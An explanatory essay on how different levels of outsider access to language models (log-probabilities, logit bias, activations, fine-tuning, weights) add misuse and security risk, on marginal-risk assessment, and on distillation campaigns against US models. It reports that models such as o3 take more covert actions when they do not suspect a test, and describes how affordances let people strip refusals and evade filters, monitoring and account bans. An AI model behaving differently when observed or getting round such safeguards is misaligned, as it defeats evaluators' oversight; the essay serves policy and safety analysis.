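# How much misuse and security risk each level of access to an AI model adds

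## The parts of a language model an outsider can be given access to

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train one on a very large amount of text, train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and then sell access to it through a chat product or an API, which lets a customer's software exchange text with the model. Sending prompts and reading the replies is called plain querying, and most people use models only in this way.

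Some outsiders get more access than others. A business customer may see how probable each word of a reply was, a safety tester may look at the numbers inside the model while it runs, and anyone can download a whole model if its maker publishes it. Anything an outsider is allowed to do with a model or see of it is called an affordance. How much harm an affordance makes possible depends a good deal on which part of the model it gives access to, and the easiest way to understand the parts is to follow a single prompt through the model.

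### From prompt to answer

Given the prompt "The capital of Australia is", software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of, typically, a hundred thousand entries or more. Each token has its own long list of numbers, called its embedding, and these lists enter the first of a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the lists by its weights, mixes in information from the earlier tokens and passes the result on. The weights are numbers set during training and stay the same for every prompt, while the numbers passing through the layers, called activations, change with each prompt. By the middle of the stack, the activations for the last token represent something like "a city, in Australia, seat of government", spread over thousands of numbers that mean little individually.

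The final layer turns the activations into one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary had only three entries and the logits came out as 3 for "Canberra", 2 for "Sydney" and 0 for "Melbourne". A function named softmax makes probabilities of them: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. For "Canberra" that is

e³ / (e³ + e² + e⁰) = 20.1 / 28.5 ≈ 0.71

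which leaves about 0.26 for "Sydney" and 0.04 for "Melbourne". The software draws a token at random according to those odds, adds it to the text and runs the whole calculation again for the next one. Reasoning models work the same way, except that they produce a long working text, the chain of thought, before the answer.

### What each affordance opens up

Log-probabilities are the logarithms of those probabilities, here −0.35, −1.35 and −3.35. The gaps between them equal the gaps between the logits, so a customer who sees them knows the logits except for one constant added to all of them. Anyone who can query the model can estimate the same information more slowly, by asking the question a thousand times and counting how often the answer is Sydney. According to *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026), some commercial APIs, including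 OpenAI's, return log-probabilities for a limited number of the most likely tokens, and others return none.

Logit bias lets the customer add a number to a token's logit before the next token is sampled, without changing the model itself. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for its API, lists a range of −100 to 100, where −100 effectively bans the token and 100 effectively forces its selection. A bias of 2 on "Sydney" raises its probability from 0.26 to 0.72.

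The raw chain of thought is the text a model generates while working toward an answer, rather than a summary of that text. If a user asks for the capital of Australia, it might contain "Sydney" followed by a correction.

A gradient measures how much an output would change in response to a small change in each input number or weight. Someone who wants the model to answer "Sydney" but can only query it has to try one rewording after another. With gradient access, a single calculation run backwards through the layers shows which small changes to the input raise the score of "Sydney" fastest.

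An outsider can be given read or write access to a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer. With read access, a researcher can copy these numbers and check whether the model represents Canberra as Australia's capital even when it outputs "Sydney". With write access, the researcher can change the numbers mid-calculation to push the answer towards Sydney without changing the prompt or weights. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists reading and writing as separate kinds of access. The study, for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, drew on 39 experts and had financial or other support from Google.

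Fine-tuning trains the finished model further on new examples. Training on enough examples with the answer "Sydney" would shift the weights until that token had the highest logit, and the change would outlast the conversation. Customers usually upload examples to the supplier and query the altered copy, without ever holding the weights. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to organisations new to it on 7 May 2026. A customer in the developer-forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability* quoted a notice that existing active customers can start new training jobs only until 6 January 2027.

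Access to the weights provides access to all the other parts. Anyone who has the files, and computers large enough to run them, can calculate logits, gradients and activations as often as they like and fine-tune the model without anyone's permission.

### Safeguards, and what remains of them

Now suppose the prompt asks for help with a weapon. Three safeguards can prevent a useful answer. The first is refusal training, which adjusts the model's weights so that, given such a request, it assigns high logits to the tokens that begin a refusal. The second is a set of filters that run outside the model and are often smaller models. One checks the prompt and another checks the answer, and either can stop the exchange. The third is account monitoring, which looks across many exchanges for users who keep trying, and the developer can then close their accounts.

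OpenAI's API illustrates the outer two. Customers can use a moderation model to score or block inputs and outputs, and can attach an identifier for the end user to each request, which helps OpenAI find people who break its rules.

The affordances differ in which of these layers they leave standing, if the developer changes nothing else:

| Affordance | Refusal training | Filters | Account monitoring |
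|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | Stays; the odds of a refusal become visible | Stay | Stays |
| Logit bias | Stays in the weights; the customer can override the draw | Stay | Stays |
| Raw chain of thought | Stays | Must cover the working text as well as the answer | Stays |
| Gradients (hosted) | Stays; weak points become easier to find | Cannot read numbers, only text | Stays |
| Activations, read (hosted) | Stays | Cannot read numbers, only text | Stays |
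| Activations, write (hosted) | Can fail while the alteration lasts | Stay | Stays |
| Fine-tuning (hosted) | Can wear off in the altered copy | Stay; the developer can also screen the examples | Stays |
| Weights | Removable | Gone | Gone |

Account monitoring remains in place in every row but the last because it runs on the developer's computers. Developers often change other safeguards for testers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists options for evaluators that include turning the filters off and using a helpful-only model, which has not been trained to refuse requests.

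### How deep, and on whose computers

Access to a model is usually sorted into "boxes", a term from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) gave the definitions that later papers mostly follow. Black-box access lets an outsider design inputs and study outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as embeddings, some activations or the sampling probabilities. White-box access is full access, including weights, activations, gradients and fine-tuning. The paper also defines outside-the-box access, which covers source code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. These are not parts of the model, but they help outsiders find its weaknesses.

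Papers draw the lines between black-box, grey-box and white-box access differently. Charnock and colleagues count seeing the raw chain of thought as black-box access, while Hurel and colleagues, who otherwise adopt their three levels, count it as grey-box. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning on one's own data as a white-box technique. Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, class it as grey-box and reserve white-box for people who can also choose the formula that scores the model's errors during training. "Grey-box access" in a contract or press release can therefore mean anything from seeing a few probabilities to being able to retrain the model, so it is safer to state what the outsider can do with the model.

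How deep an outsider's access goes is also separate from who holds the model's weights. In hosted access, the developer runs the model and can log, limit or end its use, however deep the access goes. The alternative is to give the outsider the weights. White-box access can be hosted, although people confuse the two questions because the term suggests a downloaded model. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box access", in which the outsider can run arbitrary processes on the model indirectly but cannot copy its parameters. In their comparison of techniques, it allows everything that full white-box access allows except copying the parameters, including gradient-based attacks and fine-tuning.

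Weights can leak even when a developer shares them with only a few people. In February 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers without restricting access to the underlying files, and the full model, including its weights, appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A developer can cut off an account on a hosted model within hours, but nobody could recall the leaked copies of LLaMA.

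Outsiders can still extract some information about a hosted model. Charnock and colleagues note that log-probabilities can reveal details of its size and architecture, and warn that activations and gradients could help an outsider recover some of its parameters. They think technical, legal and physical controls can probably contain this risk.

### Misuse and security

Misuse risk is the risk that the model helps someone do harm. Security risk is the risk that someone steals the model, learns secrets about it or tampers with it. Ordinary use of a model already carries both risks. Anthropic has disclosed that a criminal used its coding agent, Claude Code, to automate break-ins that potentially affected at least 17 organisations. OpenAI has said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used large-scale automated querying to train its own models on the outputs of OpenAI's, which would be a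 security loss.

Some kinds of access add more to misuse risk, and others add more to security risk. Log-probabilities mostly add security risk, because they help a competitor learn about the model. A helpful-only model mostly adds misuse risk, because it gives a person answers that other users cannot get. Fine-tuning can add both, because a user may train the refusals away for private use, or someone may plant a hidden fault in a model that others rely on. Hurel and colleagues distinguish a jailbreak, which leaves the model unchanged and ends with the session, from manipulation of the model, which persists and affects every later user.

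A security failure can also lead to misuse, since stolen weights come without filters or monitoring. Hurel and colleagues name states and competitors as the main threat for theft, and states and criminals as the main threat for misuse. Their examples are real incidents, but many did not involve outside evaluators. Hurel and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the threats they map are still hypothetical.

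### Who gets deeper access, and why they ask for it

Paying customers are the largest group, and they get only shallow extra access, through log-probabilities, logit bias and, less and less often, fine-tuning. Vetted researchers can apply for more, as with LLaMA. Contractors get whatever their job needs, which may be material related to the model, such as instructions for preparing training data. One contracting firm working for Anthropic left a folder open to the public that contained a list of websites for use in fine-tuning.

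Evaluation firms test models for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour, often before release. OpenAI began using such outside testing with GPT-4, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the evaluation organisation METR describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. Government institutes also test models. Britain's AI Security Institute assessed 30 between 2023 and 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models before release under voluntary agreements.

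Since November 2026 some evaluators have also worked inside a developer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce working in a secure on-site environment. Apollo Research's team consists of six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The arrangement is narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff beyond the pre-approved list and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

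These evaluators want deeper access so they can find dangerous abilities that querying misses. There are far too many possible prompts to search, so a black-box tester has to guess the right ones. Casper and colleagues report that such testing has proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks and planted faults. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) compares black-box testing to biology without a microscope.

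The newer worry is that models can recognise a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3 model. When researchers removed passages speculating about being in an evaluation from the model's chain of thought, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. No one can run that experiment through queries alone, because it requires editing the model's reasoning. Anthropic found something similar by probing the activations of its Mythos Preview model, which showed signs of unspoken test awareness in 6.5 per cent of cases, compared with 0.8 per cent where the model's text mentioned it.

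Apollo does this work for the companies and stands to gain from more access, but its figures are hard to dismiss because they come from experiments, two of them on a developer's own model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the best argument for querying alone. It treats black-box access as the necessary minimum for an audit, partly on the ground that the results are bound to match the system's behaviour in practice. That guarantee fails if a model behaves differently when it detects a test.

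## What it means for one form of access to add risk

A developer deciding whether to grant deeper access needs to know how much harm it would add to the harm that ordinary access already makes possible. That quantity is the marginal risk. Let S be the set of affordances an outsider already has, and let R(S) be the expected harm: multiply the severity of each possible harm by its probability, then add up the results. The marginal risk of a new affordance a is

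R(S with a) − R(S)

while everything else stays the same, including the model, its safeguards and the people who use it. If customers with plain querying cause an expected 30 units of harm a year, and the same customers would cause 45 if they could also see log-probabilities, then log-probabilities add 15. "Marginal" does not mean small here, and nothing in the formula stops the difference from being enormous.

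### What the number depends on

How much risk an affordance adds depends on who has it. A foreign intelligence service that trains its own models gains little from a hosted fine-tuning service, while a fraudster who could never train a model may gain a great deal. R(S) also covers everyone who gets the access, so giving log-probabilities to every paying customer adds more risk than giving them to six vetted testers.

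The model's abilities matter because a form of access that removes refusals only exposes what the model can already do. If a model lacks the virology knowledge needed to help make a pathogen, a user who trains away its refusals still won't get useful help making one. If the developer offers the same fine-tuning service on a more capable model, the marginal risk can jump.

The hardest thing to establish is what the person would have used instead. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss-120b model in August 2025, it tested the model on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and two open-weight models from Chinese companies, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, did about as well. Without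 gpt-oss, people could have downloaded one of those, so judging by this test, the release added little risk.

An alternative only counts if the person would use it. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) set out three conditions for this in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation. Bad actors must know that the other model can help them, must be able to switch to it easily, and must gain nothing from using both. They question the first two because the other model's dangerous abilities may not be public, and moving from a hosted model to a downloaded one takes computing power and skill. They think the third is unlikely to hold because two models with different strengths can do more harm together than either alone.

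### Order and combination

The risk that a new form of access adds depends as much on the forms people already have as on the new one. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people a year each try once to get dangerous help from a model, and each success does one unit of harm. Text jailbreaks work for 30 of them. Log-probabilities help people search for better jailbreaks and raise that to 45, and fine-tuning raises it to 90.

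| Affordances granted | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| Plain querying | 30 |
| Plain querying and log-probabilities | 45 |
| Plain querying and fine-tuning | 90 |
| All three | 90 |

If the developer grants fine-tuning right after plain querying, it adds 60 points. Log-probabilities then add nothing, because anyone who wants a refused answer will fine-tune. In the opposite order, log-probabilities add 15 points and fine-tuning adds 45. Harm reaches 90 either way, but whether log-probabilities add risk depends on what customers could already do.

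Affordances that add no risk separately can also add risk when combined. Suppose the developer lets customers read a hosted model's activations. Reading doesn't change the model, so harm stays at 30. Write access alone might also leave harm at 30 if people who can't see the activations don't know which numbers to change. Someone with both can find the pattern associated with refusals and suppress it, raising harm to, say, 85. Comparing each affordance only with plain querying would give an added risk of zero both times and miss the 55-unit increase. S therefore has to include every affordance already available to the same person or to people working together.

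### Absolute risk, severity ratings and success rates

Absolute risk is the total, R(S with a), rather than the difference. In the table, log-probabilities after fine-tuning have a marginal risk of zero and an absolute risk of 90. Williams and colleagues note that marginal risk is usually easier to estimate, since catastrophes are rare and nobody has good data on their probability. But a company that publishes only marginal risk can make a dangerous situation look safe. According to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the periodic risk reports Anthropic introduced in 2026 are meant to cover models that pose absolute risk but add little marginal risk.

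The difference should also be given in units of harm, not as a percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Experts assign severity ratings by judging how bad the consequences of a kind of access could be. Hurel and colleagues rate six types of evaluator access this way against each of their categories of security risk. Brammer (2023), in *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, had earlier rated seven levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, partly on the judgement of a working group, and found that the risk of malicious use rises with access. Such ratings are useful for deciding where to put security controls, but they don't account for what the person could already do. Two kinds of access can both be rated "high" even if the second adds nothing to the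 first. Hurel and colleagues also left out open models, so their ratings cannot reflect what someone could download instead.

An attack success rate, the figure that most technical papers report, is the share of attempts in which a model does what its safeguards should prevent. It overstates or understates marginal risk depending on who is attacking. At a 30 per cent success rate, and if attempts are independent, a person who tries ten times has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Fine-tuning that raises the rate to 90 per cent therefore adds 60 points for someone who tries once but about 3 for someone who tries ten times. If account monitoring blocks people after two or three attempts, fine-tuning again adds most of the 60 points. A successful attack also does harm only if the answer is correct and the person can act on it, which researchers test in trials with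 human participants.

### Six steps for assessing marginal risk

Much of the later literature uses the method from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). Kapoor and colleagues designed it to assess whether publishing a model's weights adds misuse risk compared with closed models or older technology such as web search, but it works for any form of access. It can be applied, for example, to spear-phishing, in which a criminal sends a fraudulent email tailored to one victim.

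1. Identify the threat: who would do the harm, with what resources and by what method. A lone scammer and a state-backed group work differently.
2. Describe the risk that exists without the model. Scammers already write these emails by hand.
3. Describe the existing defences. Email services and operating systems filter phishing messages, whether a person or a model wrote them.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk against that background. A model whose emails land in the same filters adds little.
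5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to whatever is new. They can improve their filters, sometimes with the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how quickly models will improve or become cheaper to run.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, covering scams, disinformation, biological weapons and other threats, and judged six of them incomplete. Those six studies may still have been right about the dangers, but on their own they could not show that open weights had increased them.

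Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases. One was software that finds security flaws automatically, where they judged the marginal risk of open models low. Attackers already had such tools, defenders could use them first, and the researchers knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open model. They made this judgement in February 2024 and assumed that defenders would keep better tools than attackers and spend money on them. The criminal who automated break-ins with Claude Code did so later, using a hosted model, so someone assessing open weights would count those break-ins as existing risk.

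Kapoor and colleagues found that open models pose considerable marginal risk of fake sexual images of real people. Photo-editing software could already make such images, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced over 100,000 of them. Open models added to the risk because people without any skill could use them to depict a specific person. Many run on a phone or laptop, and users can easily get around their restrictions, while the maker of a closed model can enforce its own. Since nobody can withdraw the open models, Kapoor and colleagues recommend acting against the images and against versions of the models adapted to make them.

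The steps are not enough to decide whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework gives no way to weigh the benefits of release against the risk, and that it covers only threats someone has already thought of.

Companies adopted the term "marginal risk" faster than they adopted the comparisons needed to measure it. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, listed heightened marginal risk as one of four features of the dangers that a company's safety framework should cover. Yet according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the added risk of open weights over closed ones as unknown. A comparison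 made at release can also go out of date, because other people may fine-tune the model afterwards, so *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends deciding in advance which changes should trigger a new evaluation.

### Choosing the baseline

Someone has to choose S in the formula. Williams and colleagues list four baselines in use: what humans can do unaided, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. The choice can determine how much risk a release appears to add. Suppose expected harm was 100 with the technology of 2023, is 138 with the models now on sale, and would be 140 after a new release. The release adds 40 compared with 2023 but only 2 compared with the models now on sale. The workshop paper *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls these the pre-AI and post-AI baselines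 and finds that developers are inconsistent about saying which one they use.

AI companies' 2025 policies measured added risk against different baselines. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model, before taking safeguards into account. Microsoft compared its models with the tools then available, including open-weight models, so each new open-weight release could reduce the risk it attributed to its own models. Meta applied its "critical" threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, that threshold would not cover either of two equally dangerous models released by different companies, because the catastrophe could happen with the other one.

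*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* also points out that if a company measures the risk its model adds against the models it expects its competitors to release, it can justify being reckless by predicting that its competitors will be reckless.

### Small steps and a large total

The main objection to marginal risk concerns what happens when many of these comparisons follow one another. It has four premises:

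1. Each developer compares a new release, or a new kind of access, with what is already available.
2. It goes ahead if the increase in risk is small enough.
3. Once released, the new model or affordance becomes part of the baseline for the next decision.
4. Nobody sets a limit on the total.

From these it follows that total risk can become unacceptable although every decision passed its test. The arithmetic is simple. Let S₀ be the starting point and S₁, S₂ and so on the situation after each release:

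R(Sₙ) − R(S₀) = [R(S₁) − R(S₀)] + [R(S₂) − R(S₁)] + … + [R(Sₙ) − R(Sₙ₋₁)]

Each bracket is the marginal risk of one decision, and the left-hand side is the resulting risk to society. If three companies each release a model every month, and each release raises expected harm by 2 per cent, expected harm roughly doubles in a year. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), surveys by a large international group of experts, both warn of this effect, and the first compares it to a frog in slowly heating water.

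The blog post *marginal risk is bs* also argues that a developer can shrink each marginal risk by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace. With access, for example, a developer might show customers the five most likely tokens this year, twenty next year and all of them the year after.

Marginal risk can hide harm in another way, which Williams and colleagues illustrate with asbestos. A worker is exposed in five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. No single owner's failure to protect the worker made a difference, because exposure at the other four mines would have been enough. Each owner's marginal risk is therefore zero, even though all five caused the death. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable.

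The proposal for a fixed baseline targets premise 3. If every company measured risk against 2023, the brackets could not reset and the accumulated harm would appear in each assessment. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that this would make assessments consistent, but argues that it could put a careful company at a disadvantage while others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. The second point is fair, since a 2023 baseline gets harder to use every year because someone has to estimate what criminals would be doing today if AI had not advanced since then.

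Another reply is to drop premise 4 and cap the total risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points to industries that do this. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* makes a tolerable level of total risk a precondition for using marginal risk at all. For AI, nobody can yet estimate the total nearly that precisely, and no single developer controls it.

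European transport regulators instead require a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. Under this rule, premise 2 would permit no increase in risk. That would stop risk from accumulating, but it would also rule out any new form of access that added even slight risk. *marginal risk is bs* suggests that a limit on how fast risk may rise would at least be coherent, though nobody seems to have proposed one.

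The increments of risk may not keep adding up, because defences also improve. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* notes that better defences could keep marginal risk low even as models become more capable. Whether they will is uncertain, and a company can check only by looking at the total risk.

The objection holds against using marginal risk when the baseline moves and no one tracks the total. Developers still need to subtract the baseline, because a total cannot show them which affordance to withdraw. Someone other than the developers needs to enforce a cap on total risk. Anthropic's original 2023 policy defined the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and the company promised to pause if it could not provide them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* records that the company substantially revised the policy in February 2026, and thezvi describes the result as a plan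 rather than a set of commitments. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

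## Copying a model's abilities from its answers

Query access alone carries a serious security risk, because a customer can save a model's answers and train a competing model on them. Developers call this distillation. The model that supplies the answers is the teacher, and the model trained on them is the student.

Anthropic acknowledges in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that leading companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. The dispute is about distilling someone else's model without permission. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms both restrict using their models' output to develop competitors, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

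### How a student learns from text

Suppose a company wants its model to write better software. Its staff collect programming tasks, send them to the teacher, discard the answers that don't work and train the student on the rest. Training adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's tokens more probable, and after enough examples the student can solve similar tasks it has never seen.

A lab that trains on another model's answers pays for each answer once and can reuse it in any number of training runs. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this was why the method appealed to Chinese teams short of computing power. The number of answers can be small. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translating them with another OpenAI model and assembling 10,750 examples in two languages to further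 train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

Text gives the student less information per answer than the teacher's probabilities would. In the earlier example, the teacher gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.71, "Sydney" 0.26 and "Melbourne" 0.04. Suppose the student starts at 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. Training moves each of the student's logits in proportion to the target minus the student's current probability. If the distiller has only a single reply, "Canberra", the target is 1 for that token and 0 for the others. A distiller who has the teacher's full probabilities uses those as the targets instead.

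| Token | Teacher | Student | Push from one reply | Push from full probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.71 | 0.50 | +0.50 | +0.21 |
| Sydney | 0.26 | 0.25 | −0.25 | +0.01 |
| Melbourne | 0.04 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.21 |

Training on the single reply pushes "Sydney" and "Melbourne" down equally, although the teacher gives one a much higher probability than the other. If the distiller asked the question thousands of times, the pushes from text would average out to the figures in the last column. But a thousand-token answer has a thousand such points, and sampling thousands of times at each one is impractical.

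When researchers introduced the term in 2015, distillation meant training a model to match the teacher's probabilities. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that customers cannot do this through commercial APIs, which don't expose enough information. Outsiders who distil a closed model therefore train mostly on text. The few probabilities that some APIs return can still reveal other information, including parts of a model's final layer.

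Developers who hold the teacher's weights can do better still by having the teacher score every token of an answer the student writes. In reinforcement learning, the main alternative, software rewards a model's successful attempts at a task, so each attempt yields only one number. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), one developer reported better results from the teacher's scores than from reinforcement learning, in about a tenth of the computing time.

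### What raw reasoning adds

A final answer gives only the teacher model's conclusion, while the raw chain of thought also shows its method. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tried to measure the difference by training Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, on material from three commercial models. It then tested the model on GSM8K, which contains school word problems, and on MATH, which contains harder competition problems. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

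| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.76 | 1.01 |
| Questions and answers only | 3.43 | 11.25 |
| Reasoning from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75 | 12.09 |
| Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57 | 16.33 |
| Reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78 | 14.83 |

Reasoning accounted for nearly the whole gain on the school problems but added between 1 and 5 points on the competition problems, where answers alone produced most of the gain. The student also started from almost nothing, so the first column is weak evidence about a company whose own model already handles school mathematics.

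A student model can learn a lot from a teacher model's ordinary replies even when the teacher's reasoning mode is off, because a reply to a mathematics problem usually includes some working. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) trained two students on replies from a large Qwen model with its reasoning mode off. Llama-3.1-8B gained 29.8 points on GSM8K and DeepSeek-Math-7B gained 49.5.

Lambert thinks raw reasoning matters more to companies building reasoning models. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (posted as natolambert), he argues that developers would find the data very hard to train on without it and that they get it by working around the API's intended behaviour. Anthropic describes two such attempts. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, and Moonshot later tried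 to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

### A copy is not a stolen model

Stealing a model's weights gives the thief all of its abilities, whereas distilling it requires a student model and the computers to train it, and the student learns only what the answers demonstrate. In the campaigns that Anthropic reported, the prompts focused on coding, tool use and agentic reasoning, which means planning long tasks that a model carries out by itself.

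A distilled model can fall short of its teacher in ways that benchmarks miss. A White House memorandum of April 2026 conceded that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but can look comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, argues that this no longer always holds, citing the hacking abilities of the Chinese model GLM 5.1. Lambert notes that Anthropic's mid-sized model, Claude Sonnet, was for a time ahead of the larger Opus, which he attributes largely to good distillation from Opus. A distilled model's owner can keep training it after the copying ends, so it can surpass its teacher.

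Filters and account monitoring cannot carry over to the student because they run on the teacher's side, separately from its answers. Refusals carry over only if the student's training examples include them, and a distiller has little reason to keep them. Anthropic therefore says that distilled models are unlikely to retain its safeguards. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who signed the memorandum, went further, warning that the campaigns let foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols", as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

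Neither Anthropic nor the White House gave a measurement of this. When a teacher model refuses to explain how to make a weapon, that explanation stays out of the training data. The student's developer can also train it to refuse, whatever the teacher did. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude to write replies to politically sensitive questions that would pass Chinese censorship, probably to steer its own models away from those subjects. General skills are the larger danger. A student that learns from Claude how to work through a long programming task has also learned skills useful for breaking into computers, and only its developer can decide what safeguards to add.

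Student models also pick up traits that nobody meant to copy. Lambert says some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude because the phrase recurs in the text they trained on. More copying may leave more of these traces, as the title of *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) indicates. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, reviewed Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 and found researchers developing ways to hide the evidence of copying.

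### The accusations of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI made the first prominent accusation after DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, alleging that DeepSeek had jailbroken OpenAI's API to obtain hidden reasoning traces. In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and to collect outputs systematically, according to the law and policy site Just Security.

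On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the prompts aimed at |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
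| MiniMax | over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that run large networks of accounts and replace each one that Anthropic bans. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at a time and mixed distillation prompts with other customers' requests. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, observations by other companies. It has not published the records, and it competes with the companies it accuses.

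Within months, Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank. The exchanges took place between 22 April and 5 June 2026, through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts.

In a memorandum issued on 23 April, NSTM-4, the White House accused foreign entities, mainly based in China, of using coordinated proxy accounts and jailbreaks to extract abilities from American models (Digital Policy Alert, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*). A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a bill that would require a public list of the entities responsible and authorise sanctions against them (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*).

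In a joint advisory on 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese AI companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and covered Claude as well as models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. The agencies wrote that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, as quoted by the news site CyberScoop.

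The evidence for some of the advisory's other claims is weaker. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies say the Chinese government is likely aware of the distillation but present no direct evidence that it directs it. The advisory also links DeepSeek's V3 and R1 to a campaign that targeted models ranging from GPT-4 variants to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later, when only the GPT-4 variants on that list were publicly available, so the other models could only have helped with later versions.

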